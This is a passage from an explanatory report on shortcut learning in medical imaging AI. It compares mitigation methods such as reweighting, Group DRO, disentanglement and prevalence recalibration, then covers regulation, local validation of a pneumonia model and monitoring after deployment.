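Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few patients get large weights. A common estimate of the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is 1,280 here instead of 2,000. If the mark matched the label in 95% of patients, it would be only 380. Matching also reduces precision, since keeping 200 patients from each cell means discarding 1,200 of the 2,000. Developers can also oversample by repeating the rare patients, but the copies add no new information. If a cell is empty, as when every COVID-19 film comes from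 one collection, weighting cannot correct the imbalance because the cell has no patients to weight.

Balancing gets harder as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes/no attributes and a yes/no label make 2,048 cells, more than hospital A has patients.

Developers can also alter the images, for instance by cropping out a marker or covering random patches so that a network can't depend on any one patch. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that random changes suit photographs of large objects better than medical images, where they may hide a small sign of disease.

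### Using the edge of the film

Datasets don't record a scanner's signature, so developers can't count patients with and without it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, used part of the image as a substitute. For chest X-rays, the unwanted signal, or nuisance, was a four-pixel-wide border, which contains traces of the scanner but should contain no sign of pneumonia. They trained a network to predict the label from the border alone and used its predictions as $P(y \mid z)$ in the weights.

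Reweighting may not be enough if a feature mixes disease and nuisance. Suppose that the lung area looks brighter with pneumonia and also with certain scanners. Brightness still predicts pneumonia in the weighted data, so a model can use it. At a hospital that uses those scanners mostly for healthy people, the model would then overestimate their risk. Puli and colleagues therefore add a second step, which looks for a representation $r(x)$ that predicts the label but is unrelated to the nuisance:

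$$\max_{\theta,\, r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))\big] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big)$$

The expectation is over the reweighted data, $I$ is mutual information, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A representation can satisfy this objective by using the border to correct the lung's brightness, so the network doesn't have to ignore the scanner altogether.

The test combined films from Stanford and Boston. In training, 90% of the pneumonia films came from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, and the test set reversed these proportions. A model trained the ordinary way was 89% accurate on new films with the training pattern but 37% accurate on the reversed films, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The new method scored 75% on films with the training pattern and 61% on the reversed films. A variant that generated artificial films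 instead of reweighting real ones scored only 41% on the reversed films.

So the method removed much of the reliance, but 61% accuracy is far from clinically useful. The films were only 32 × 32 pixels, which probably limited every model. Puli and colleagues also had no shortcut-free model for comparison, because they didn't know all the factors that linked the films' appearance to the label.

### Training for the worst group

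Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do very badly on a small group if it does well on a large one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently fares worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of patients in group $g$. To deal with a shortcut, developers usually make one group for each combination of label and shortcut, which gives four groups at hospital A. Three rules with the same average error there differ greatly in their worst group:

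| Rule | Average error | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 20% | 100% |
| Both features, guessing when they disagree | 20% | 60% |
| Lung sign only | 20% | 20% |

The worst groups are the sick without the mark and the healthy with it. Group DRO would choose the lung sign here.

Group DRO needs the shortcut's value for every training patient, though not for new patients. It also needs reasonably large groups. Puli and colleagues point out that if the nuisance is as detailed as the border of a film, almost every patient forms a separate group, which makes the network more likely to memorise the training data. Even with well-defined groups, a correction may work only on data from the same source as the training data, as Yang and colleagues found when correcting fairness gaps.

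Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training patients. Developers train one model, find the patients it misclassifies and give them extra weight when training a second model. If the first model at hospital A learned only the mark, its 400 mistakes would be the sick patients without the mark and the healthy patients with it, and counting each of them four times would balance the table. The method works less well when the first model's mistakes have other causes, such as wrong labels, because the patients affected also get extra weight.

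### Removing the shortcut from the representation

Adversarial removal trains the disease model so that a second network can't predict the shortcut from the disease model's representation. Yang and colleagues tested this approach as DANN.

Disentanglement divides the representation into two parts instead. One part, $z_1$, has to predict the disease, and the other, $z_2$, has to predict the shortcut. Training penalises any statistical dependence $D$ between them:

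$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{disease}}(z_1) + L_{\text{shortcut}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared three ways to measure $D$. Distance correlation is zero only when the two parts are independent. MINE trains another network to estimate their mutual information. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of the two parts.

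They used three datasets, each with one known shortcut:

- In Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was the thickness of the writing.
- In chest X-rays from Stanford, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex.
- In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the task was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the scanner.

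The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. In the hardest test set, this relationship was reversed. The table shows the AUROC on that test set and the training time for the chest X-rays. "Balanced" means Müller and Berens also oversampled the rare combinations.

| Method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Balanced only | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
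| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Adversarial, balanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation, balanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 |
| MMD, balanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 |

Müller and Berens report that MINE and balanced distance correlation performed best, and they prefer balanced distance correlation because it is faster. On the digits, it took three minutes, while MINE took more than eight hours.

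Their claim that disentanglement improves on balancing alone rests mainly on the retinal scans. For the chest X-rays, simple oversampling was within one point of both winning methods, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs. Disentanglement did clearly change how the X-ray models encoded sex. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after balancing and 54% after balanced distance correlation (chance is 50%). The balanced model therefore still encoded sex, but this hardly reduced its performance on this test.

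The distance correlation penalty helped little on the chest X-rays until Müller and Berens balanced the data. This is probably because two parts that correctly predict two strongly related labels must themselves be related, so the penalty conflicts with accurate prediction. Balancing removes the conflict, but this doesn't explain why MINE did well without balancing.

MMD separated the two parts worst. Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but the way they used it may have a more basic problem. If the two parts were identical, their distributions would be too, so the penalty would be zero even though each part completely determined the other. This could explain why, with MMD and balancing, the part meant for digits predicted writing thickness with 98% accuracy.

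The benefit depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the digits, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training images. On the retinal scans, the gains began at around 90%, and at 98% the best methods raised AUROC by 0.40 to 0.50. On the chest X-rays, several methods helped when the shortcut matched the label in 70–85% of images. A developer with a weak shortcut may therefore gain little from these methods. Every experiment also assumed a single shortcut that was already labelled.

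### Borrowing features from another diagnosis

An early approach avoids balancing the data for the target disease. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) tested it on heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. The training data were skewed so that an attribute such as age over 63 matched the diagnosis perfectly, but the two were unrelated in the test data.

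Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without this skew. They then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. They expected the frozen layers to carry little information about age, because the first task did not require learning it. With age as the shortcut, AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 after ordinary training.

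The test set had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.73–0.92 and 0.54–0.77), although a paired comparison supported the difference. Part of the gain came from the pretraining, because the new method used two large public X-ray collections that ordinary training did not. Jabbour and colleagues checked this by leaving out the pneumonia step, and the results were worse.

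The method can tolerate a weak shortcut in the pneumonia data. When the researchers added an artificial shortcut, an image filter, the method still helped if the filter was weakly associated with pneumonia, but a strong association removed most of the benefit for filters that were easy or moderately easy to detect. The method also depends on the two diseases sharing visible signs, as pneumonia and heart failure do when both cause fluid in the lungs.

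Later methods use the same idea with a small balanced dataset instead of a second disease. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of an ordinary model on balanced data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* trains a small "teacher" network on the balanced data and uses its intermediate layers to guide a larger network, which would overfit if trained on so few images.

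### Recalibrating each shortcut group

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that developers can leave the representation alone. Ordinary training teaches a model how common the disease is among patients with the shortcut and among those without it. If a score $r$ reflects a prevalence of $\pi_g$ in group $g$, multiplying its odds by two factors gives the odds of the corresponding score $r'$ at a common prevalence $\pi^*$:

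$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \times \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

At hospital A, pneumonia affects 80% of marked patients and 20% of unmarked ones. With $\pi^*$ set to 50%, the model that counts both features changes as follows:

| Lung sign | Scanner mark | Original risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 20% |
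| No | No | 6% | 20% |

The result is exactly the lung-sign model. Its AUROC is 0.80 at all three hospitals in the earlier comparison, including the one where the mark's association is reversed and the original model scored 0.50. The same step can't help a model that uses only the mark, because it would then assign every patient a risk of 50%.

Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation data, weighted so that sick and healthy patients count equally. They tested this method on collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the shortcut. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of the other patients did not. One test compared patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain with patients who had neither, and another compared patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung.

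| Network and data | AUROC with the pattern, before → after | AUROC against the pattern, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, Stanford | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, Stanford | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |

The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the foundation models MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. Recalibration needs no access to a network's internal layers, which is an advantage for a hospital that buys a finished model.

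The first row is good evidence that an ordinary network which seems to have learned only the drain can still contain information about the disease. The paper says recalibration raised both AUROCs to 0.73, but the first fell to that value from 0.995. The method also can't improve the ranking among patients with a drain or among those without one, because it normally keeps the order within each group the same. All of the gain comes from comparisons between the two groups.

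The results are also uncertain because the test sets were small. Each dataset had 100 test images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 sick and 25 healthy patients has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The paper reports much smaller margins, but they cover only differences between training runs. After recalibration, both foundation models did better on images that went against the pattern than on images that followed it, which could be overcorrection or chance.

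The method assumes that the hospital knows whether each new patient has the shortcut. For drains, this would take a person or a second model. Kina and Petersen used such a model to label the Stanford films, then discarded all those it was unsure about, which a hospital couldn't do with its patients. They also offer a version that works during training and doesn't need the shortcut's value for new patients. It adds a penalty when average scores differ between groups of patients with the same disease status:

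$$L_{\text{CSM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_g\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid g,\, y=1]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_g\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid g,\, y=0]\big)$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation across groups. For DenseNet on the Stanford films, this version came second to recalibrating an ordinary model.

A recalibrated probability no longer matches the patient's risk at the original hospital. At hospital A, a marked patient with the lung sign has a 94% risk. The recalibrated figure of 80% is correct only where the mark is uninformative and half of the patients are sick. A hospital with a different prevalence would have to recalibrate again.

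### Do any of these methods beat ordinary training?

Domain generalisation is the attempt to train a model on several sources so that it works on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides the best-known evidence against special training methods for this. It introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of the specialised methods. A later summary in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

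Critics reply that these benchmarks don't test whether a model avoids shortcuts. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, the shortcut in many popular datasets doesn't change in a way that makes relying on it harmful, so models that use it score higher. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced its own benchmark, cites a satellite dataset in which the test images are years newer than the training images but the shortcut's relationship with the label is not reversed.

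Hospital A's combined model, for example, still outperforms the lung-sign model at a new hospital where the mark's association weakens only moderately. A benchmark built from two such hospitals would correctly show that removing the shortcut makes a model worse at those hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a useful benchmark must reverse the shortcut's association or weaken it enough.

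The critics are right about the benchmarks, but specialised methods don't necessarily beat ordinary training on a better one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reversed the shortcut, and the methods it tested clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut. Müller and Berens obtained larger gains, probably in part because their methods used a label for the shortcut itself, whereas many domain-generalisation methods use only a label for each image's source.

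### When one shortcut replaces another

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut may increase its reliance on others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using UrbanCars, a set of images with several controlled shortcuts, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One would expect this from training. If a text marker and a scanner signature on a film each identify the hospital, using the signature lowers the loss only slightly while the marker is available, but much more once the marker is gone.

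Developers can look for several shortcuts before removing any. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* proposes a method that identifies the relevant shortcuts, then trains a model that doesn't depend on them. Developers can also balance the data on a shared cause, such as the hospital, which addresses the marker and the signature together. After either step, they should repeat the audit on the new model, because tests of the old one may have missed a shortcut it barely used.

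Removing a feature can also lower accuracy if the feature carries information about the disease. At hospital A, a model that doesn't use the mark has an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.896, and this loss lasts for as long as the hospital keeps its scanner routine. The loss may be permanent for a feature such as age, whose link with a disease can hold everywhere. Jabbour and colleagues also distinguish associations that hold everywhere from those that might not, and target only the second kind. The formulas above can't be used to tell the two apart, so developers have to decide which kind they are dealing with before they choose a method.

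### Choosing a method by what is known

If developers know the shortcut and have recorded it for every patient, balancing the data is a sensible first step. It takes little extra work and performed nearly as well as the best methods on the Stanford X-rays. They can then test whether Group DRO or distance correlation adds anything. If they can't retrain the network but will know the shortcut's value for each new patient, they can recalibrate.

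If developers know the shortcut but haven't recorded it, they can label a sample by hand and train a detector to label the rest, as Kina and Petersen did for drains. Labelling may also produce a small balanced set, which is enough to retrain the last layer. For a signal that covers the whole image, the border of the film can serve as a substitute, provided it contains no sign of the disease.

If developers don't know what the shortcut is, the methods for reducing reliance on it are weaker. Just Train Twice relies on the first model's mistakes to identify patients for whom the shortcut fails, and invariant risk minimisation relies on the shortcut's association with the outcome varying among the training hospitals. Ensembles that abstain when their members disagree don't help if every member has learned the same shortcut.

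Unknown shortcuts also make it hard to tune any method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. Most of the methods here have a setting, such as $\lambda$, that controls how strongly they act against the shortcut. If developers tune this setting for accuracy on ordinary validation data, where the shortcut still works, they will tend to pick a value that leaves the shortcut in place. They need at least a small validation set in which the shortcut and the disease are unrelated, and they can't deliberately build one for a shortcut that nobody has found.

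## Evidence to require before and after deployment

Journal editors, regulators and hospitals can turn down a model whose developers haven't tested which features it relies on, but the rules and guidelines they use mostly concern how accurate a model is and for whom. A hospital that wants to know whether a model relies on shortcuts usually has to question the vendor and test the model on its own patients.

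### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explain how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. They should also provide the model as a formula, code or an interface, or state any restrictions on access. The checklist also covers studies that only develop a model, so external validation is optional. Researchers need to report differences between hospitals only if they examined them.

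No item requires evidence of which features a model relies on. Researchers have to define every predictor, but for an X-ray model the predictor is the whole film, including any watermark. A paper on the four-hospital watermark model could therefore satisfy every item. Collins and colleagues state that their guidance covers reporting and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging such studies. It has 16 questions on model development and 18 on evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* says the questions cover data leakage, the validation strategy and whether each predictor would be available at the time of use. *Machine learning-based mortality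 risk prediction models* adds that the tool has criteria for algorithmic bias and representative data, which are relevant to subgroups.

These descriptions mention neither a test of feature reliance nor a rule that every model needs external validation. The question about availability would identify a sepsis model that uses an antibiotic order placed after the prediction, but not one that uses a lactate order placed ten minutes before it. A low risk of bias means only that a study's accuracy figures are credible for the patients it covered, as the watermark model's figures would be.

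The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, comes closest to examining which features a model relies on. It starts from the concern that models learn spurious correlates. Auditors list the ways a model could fail at a clinical task, trace what could cause each failure and consider the harm to patients. They then examine the model's errors, compare subgroups and run adversarial tests, which alter the inputs to provoke mistakes and can reveal the features behind them. External validation can inform the audit but isn't a fixed requirement. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share the work.

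All three are voluntary unless a journal, regulator or buyer insists on them.

### Binding rules and guidance

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA special controls | Yes, for one class of device | In force for some AI software |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | No | Final since August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | No | Draft since January 2025 |
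| EU medical device regulations | Yes | In force, with a reform under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements for medical devices | Yes | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. For one class of device, it sets binding conditions called special controls. On 30 November 2026, the FDA published orders adding such controls to its regulations for two kinds of software (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). One kind analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera, and its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

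FDA's draft life-cycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI devices more broadly. It has appendices on performance validation and on a model card, a short summary of a model and its test results. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft also includes advice for manufacturers on how to describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale. But all its recommendations are nonbinding. In October 2026 the FDA made finalising the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. An earlier FDA agenda had put it on the lower-priority list.

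A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance, lets a manufacturer update a device without a new application for each change. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this exemption holds only if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the updated device. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on what else to include is nonbinding.

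Like D'Amour and colleagues' retrained copies, an updated model could meet the accuracy target in one of these plans and still rely on different features from the version the FDA reviewed. The plan could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to repeat its reliance tests on every new version.

Some models based on health records may avoid FDA review. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that US law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images. One condition of the exclusion is that clinicians can understand the basis of a recommendation. Under guidance from January 2026, a summary of the software's general approach can be enough, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*. A doctor who read that a sepsis model uses vital signs, test results and orders would not learn from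 this that a score had risen because of their own lactate order. However, the guidance treats time-critical use as a reason to regulate software as a device, which could make many sepsis alerts subject to review.

#### European Union

Manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices already need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks compliance. They also have to file periodic safety reports and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds requirements for devices that contain AI and need a notified body's assessment. These were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. (The date of 2 December 2027 is for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment.)

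The AI Act's requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, among other risks. A notified body could reasonably ask for evidence about shortcuts under any of these headings, but the Act prescribes no particular test for shortcuts. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

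Three parts of the amended Act matter for hospitals:

- A model already on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that there is a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities.
- By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.
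- Hospitals that use high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for harmful bias, if this is strictly necessary and they apply strict safeguards. They have no duty to do so.

Device law may change first, though the changes are still only proposals. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed putting some software in a lower risk class and cutting surveillance audits to one every two years, as Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It wants to remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission write rules specific to AI devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

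### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital can find out how a model will perform on its own scanners and patients, which a certificate can't show, by testing the model on old records and then running it silently. In a silent run, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the results. This also reveals technical faults, such as a measurement that reaches the model under the wrong code.

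*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% had evaluated accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated bias. So about 40% of all hospitals both used models and had checked their accuracy locally. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a brief check to a full validation.

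### A hospital considers a pneumonia model

Suppose that a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year on a fixed scanner and 10,000 on portable ones. It wants a model that moves films with likely pneumonia to the front of the radiologists' queue. A vendor offers one with a reported AUROC of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 85%. The hospital asks the vendor:

- Which hospitals, years and scanners supplied the development data, and which hospitals supplied only test data?
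- How did the developers decide which films showed pneumonia?
- What is the AUROC within each hospital and for each type of scanner? (A pooled figure can be too high, as Zech and colleagues found.)
- Which features did the developers test for reliance, and what did they find?
- Will the vendor give notice before it changes the model?

Before testing the model, the hospital sets a limit. At a threshold that flags no more than 20% of patients without pneumonia, the model must detect at least 75% of those with it, on each type of scanner. Two radiologists who don't know the scores then label films until they have 200 with pneumonia and 400 without for each type. At the vendor's threshold, the model flags:

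| Scanner | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 188 of 200 (94%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Fixed | 110 of 200 (55%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The model flags more portable films whether or not the patient has pneumonia, as it would if it relied on the scanner. But patients too ill to walk may have more obvious pneumonia, or other conditions that resemble it. To separate these explanations, the hospital finds 60 patients without pneumonia who had both kinds of film within a day. The model flags only the portable film in 27 of them and only the fixed film in 2. If the type of film made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The model therefore relies on something about portable films, though it could be the patient's position in bed rather than the machine.

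The hospital could buy the model despite this reliance if a separate threshold for each scanner solved the problem. To test this, it lowers the threshold for fixed-scanner films until the model flags 20% of patients without pneumonia. At that threshold, the model detects 128 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (64%, 95% confidence interval 57% to 70%). The whole interval is below the limit, so the hospital rejects the model. If 300 patients a year have pneumonia on a fixed-scanner film, the model would miss about 108 of them. Staff may be less worried about these patients because they walked to the X-ray room, so these patients could benefit most from an alert.

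If the model had detected 85% of cases on films from fixed scanners and had also passed the test on portable ones, the hospital could have adopted it despite its reliance on the scanner. The hospital would then have needed to watch for changes in which patients get portable X-rays.

### Monitoring after deployment

Input drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, is the easiest thing to monitor because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Hospitals often track each input separately, which can miss the changes that matter for a shortcut. Suppose that hospital A uses the model that counts both the lung sign and the scanner mark, and then changes who gets the portable scanner:

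| Share of films | Original routine | Mark unrelated to pneumonia | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lung sign | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With the mark | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With both | 34% | 25% | 16% |

The model becomes much worse at ranking patients even though neither feature changes in frequency. The share of films with both features does change, and so does the share with the highest score. Hospitals should therefore track the model's scores as well as its inputs. Scores can also change when the model is not at fault, such as during a flu season, so a change is only a reason to investigate.

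To monitor calibration, the hospital should add up the predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of actual cases, both overall and in each important subgroup. If the model predicts 40 cases on portable films and 20 on fixed ones, but the true numbers are 25 and 35, the overall total of 60 is correct even though both subgroup totals are wrong.

Diagnoses can be confirmed late, and the early ones aren't typical. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, and doctors confirm 60 obvious cases within two days and the other 40 within a month. If the model flagged 57 of the early cases and 20 of the late ones, its sensitivity would appear to be 95% after two days but would really be 77%. The hospital can avoid this error by waiting until every patient in the comparison has had the same follow-up.

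The model's alerts can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 80 of them, along with 80 other patients, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of the deteriorations. The records then show 60 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged. The model's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of alerts followed by deterioration from 50% to 25%, because the alerts led to effective treatment. Retraining on these records could make the model predict low risk for patients like those it helped, much as the pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as protective.

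A diagnostic model can appear more accurate than it is if radiologists who see its alerts become more willing to record pneumonia on doubtful films. To check for this, the hospital can have radiologists who can't see the alerts read a random sample of films. The sample should include films the model didn't flag, because missed cases may otherwise go unnoticed.

The hospital should also keep its original labelled films and run each new version of the model on them before staff use it, especially when the update is made under a change control plan.

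### The cost to small hospitals

If each radiologist takes two minutes per film, labelling the 1,200 films in the example takes 80 hours in total, and finding enough cases takes longer. A hospital with a quarter of the patients would need just as many films for the same precision, but it would have only 75 fixed-scanner cases a year and need more than two and a half years to collect 200.

Requiring every hospital to do such a test could therefore leave small hospitals without useful models. These hospitals may have the fewest radiologists, and so the most to gain from a good model, but they may also differ most from the places that supplied the development data. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent gap between the large academic centres that develop and validate AI tools and the wider range of clinics that might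 use them. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those belonging to a larger health system, were more likely to evaluate models locally. The hospitals with the least money may therefore be using models that nobody has tested on their patients.

A smaller test seems a reasonable minimum, because it can still detect a severe failure. If a model finds 28 of 50 pneumonia cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 42% and 69%. That whole range is below the 75% limit, so the result is enough to reject the model. Hospitals could also share a protocol and a team of readers, and vendors could pay part of the cost, as long as each hospital gets its own results.

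A small test is less useful for approving a model. If the model finds 43 of 50 cases, the interval runs from 74% to 93%, so the hospital can't be sure the model meets the limit. The hospital could continue the silent run until it has more cases, or use the model only to order the queue while radiologists read every film within a fixed time.
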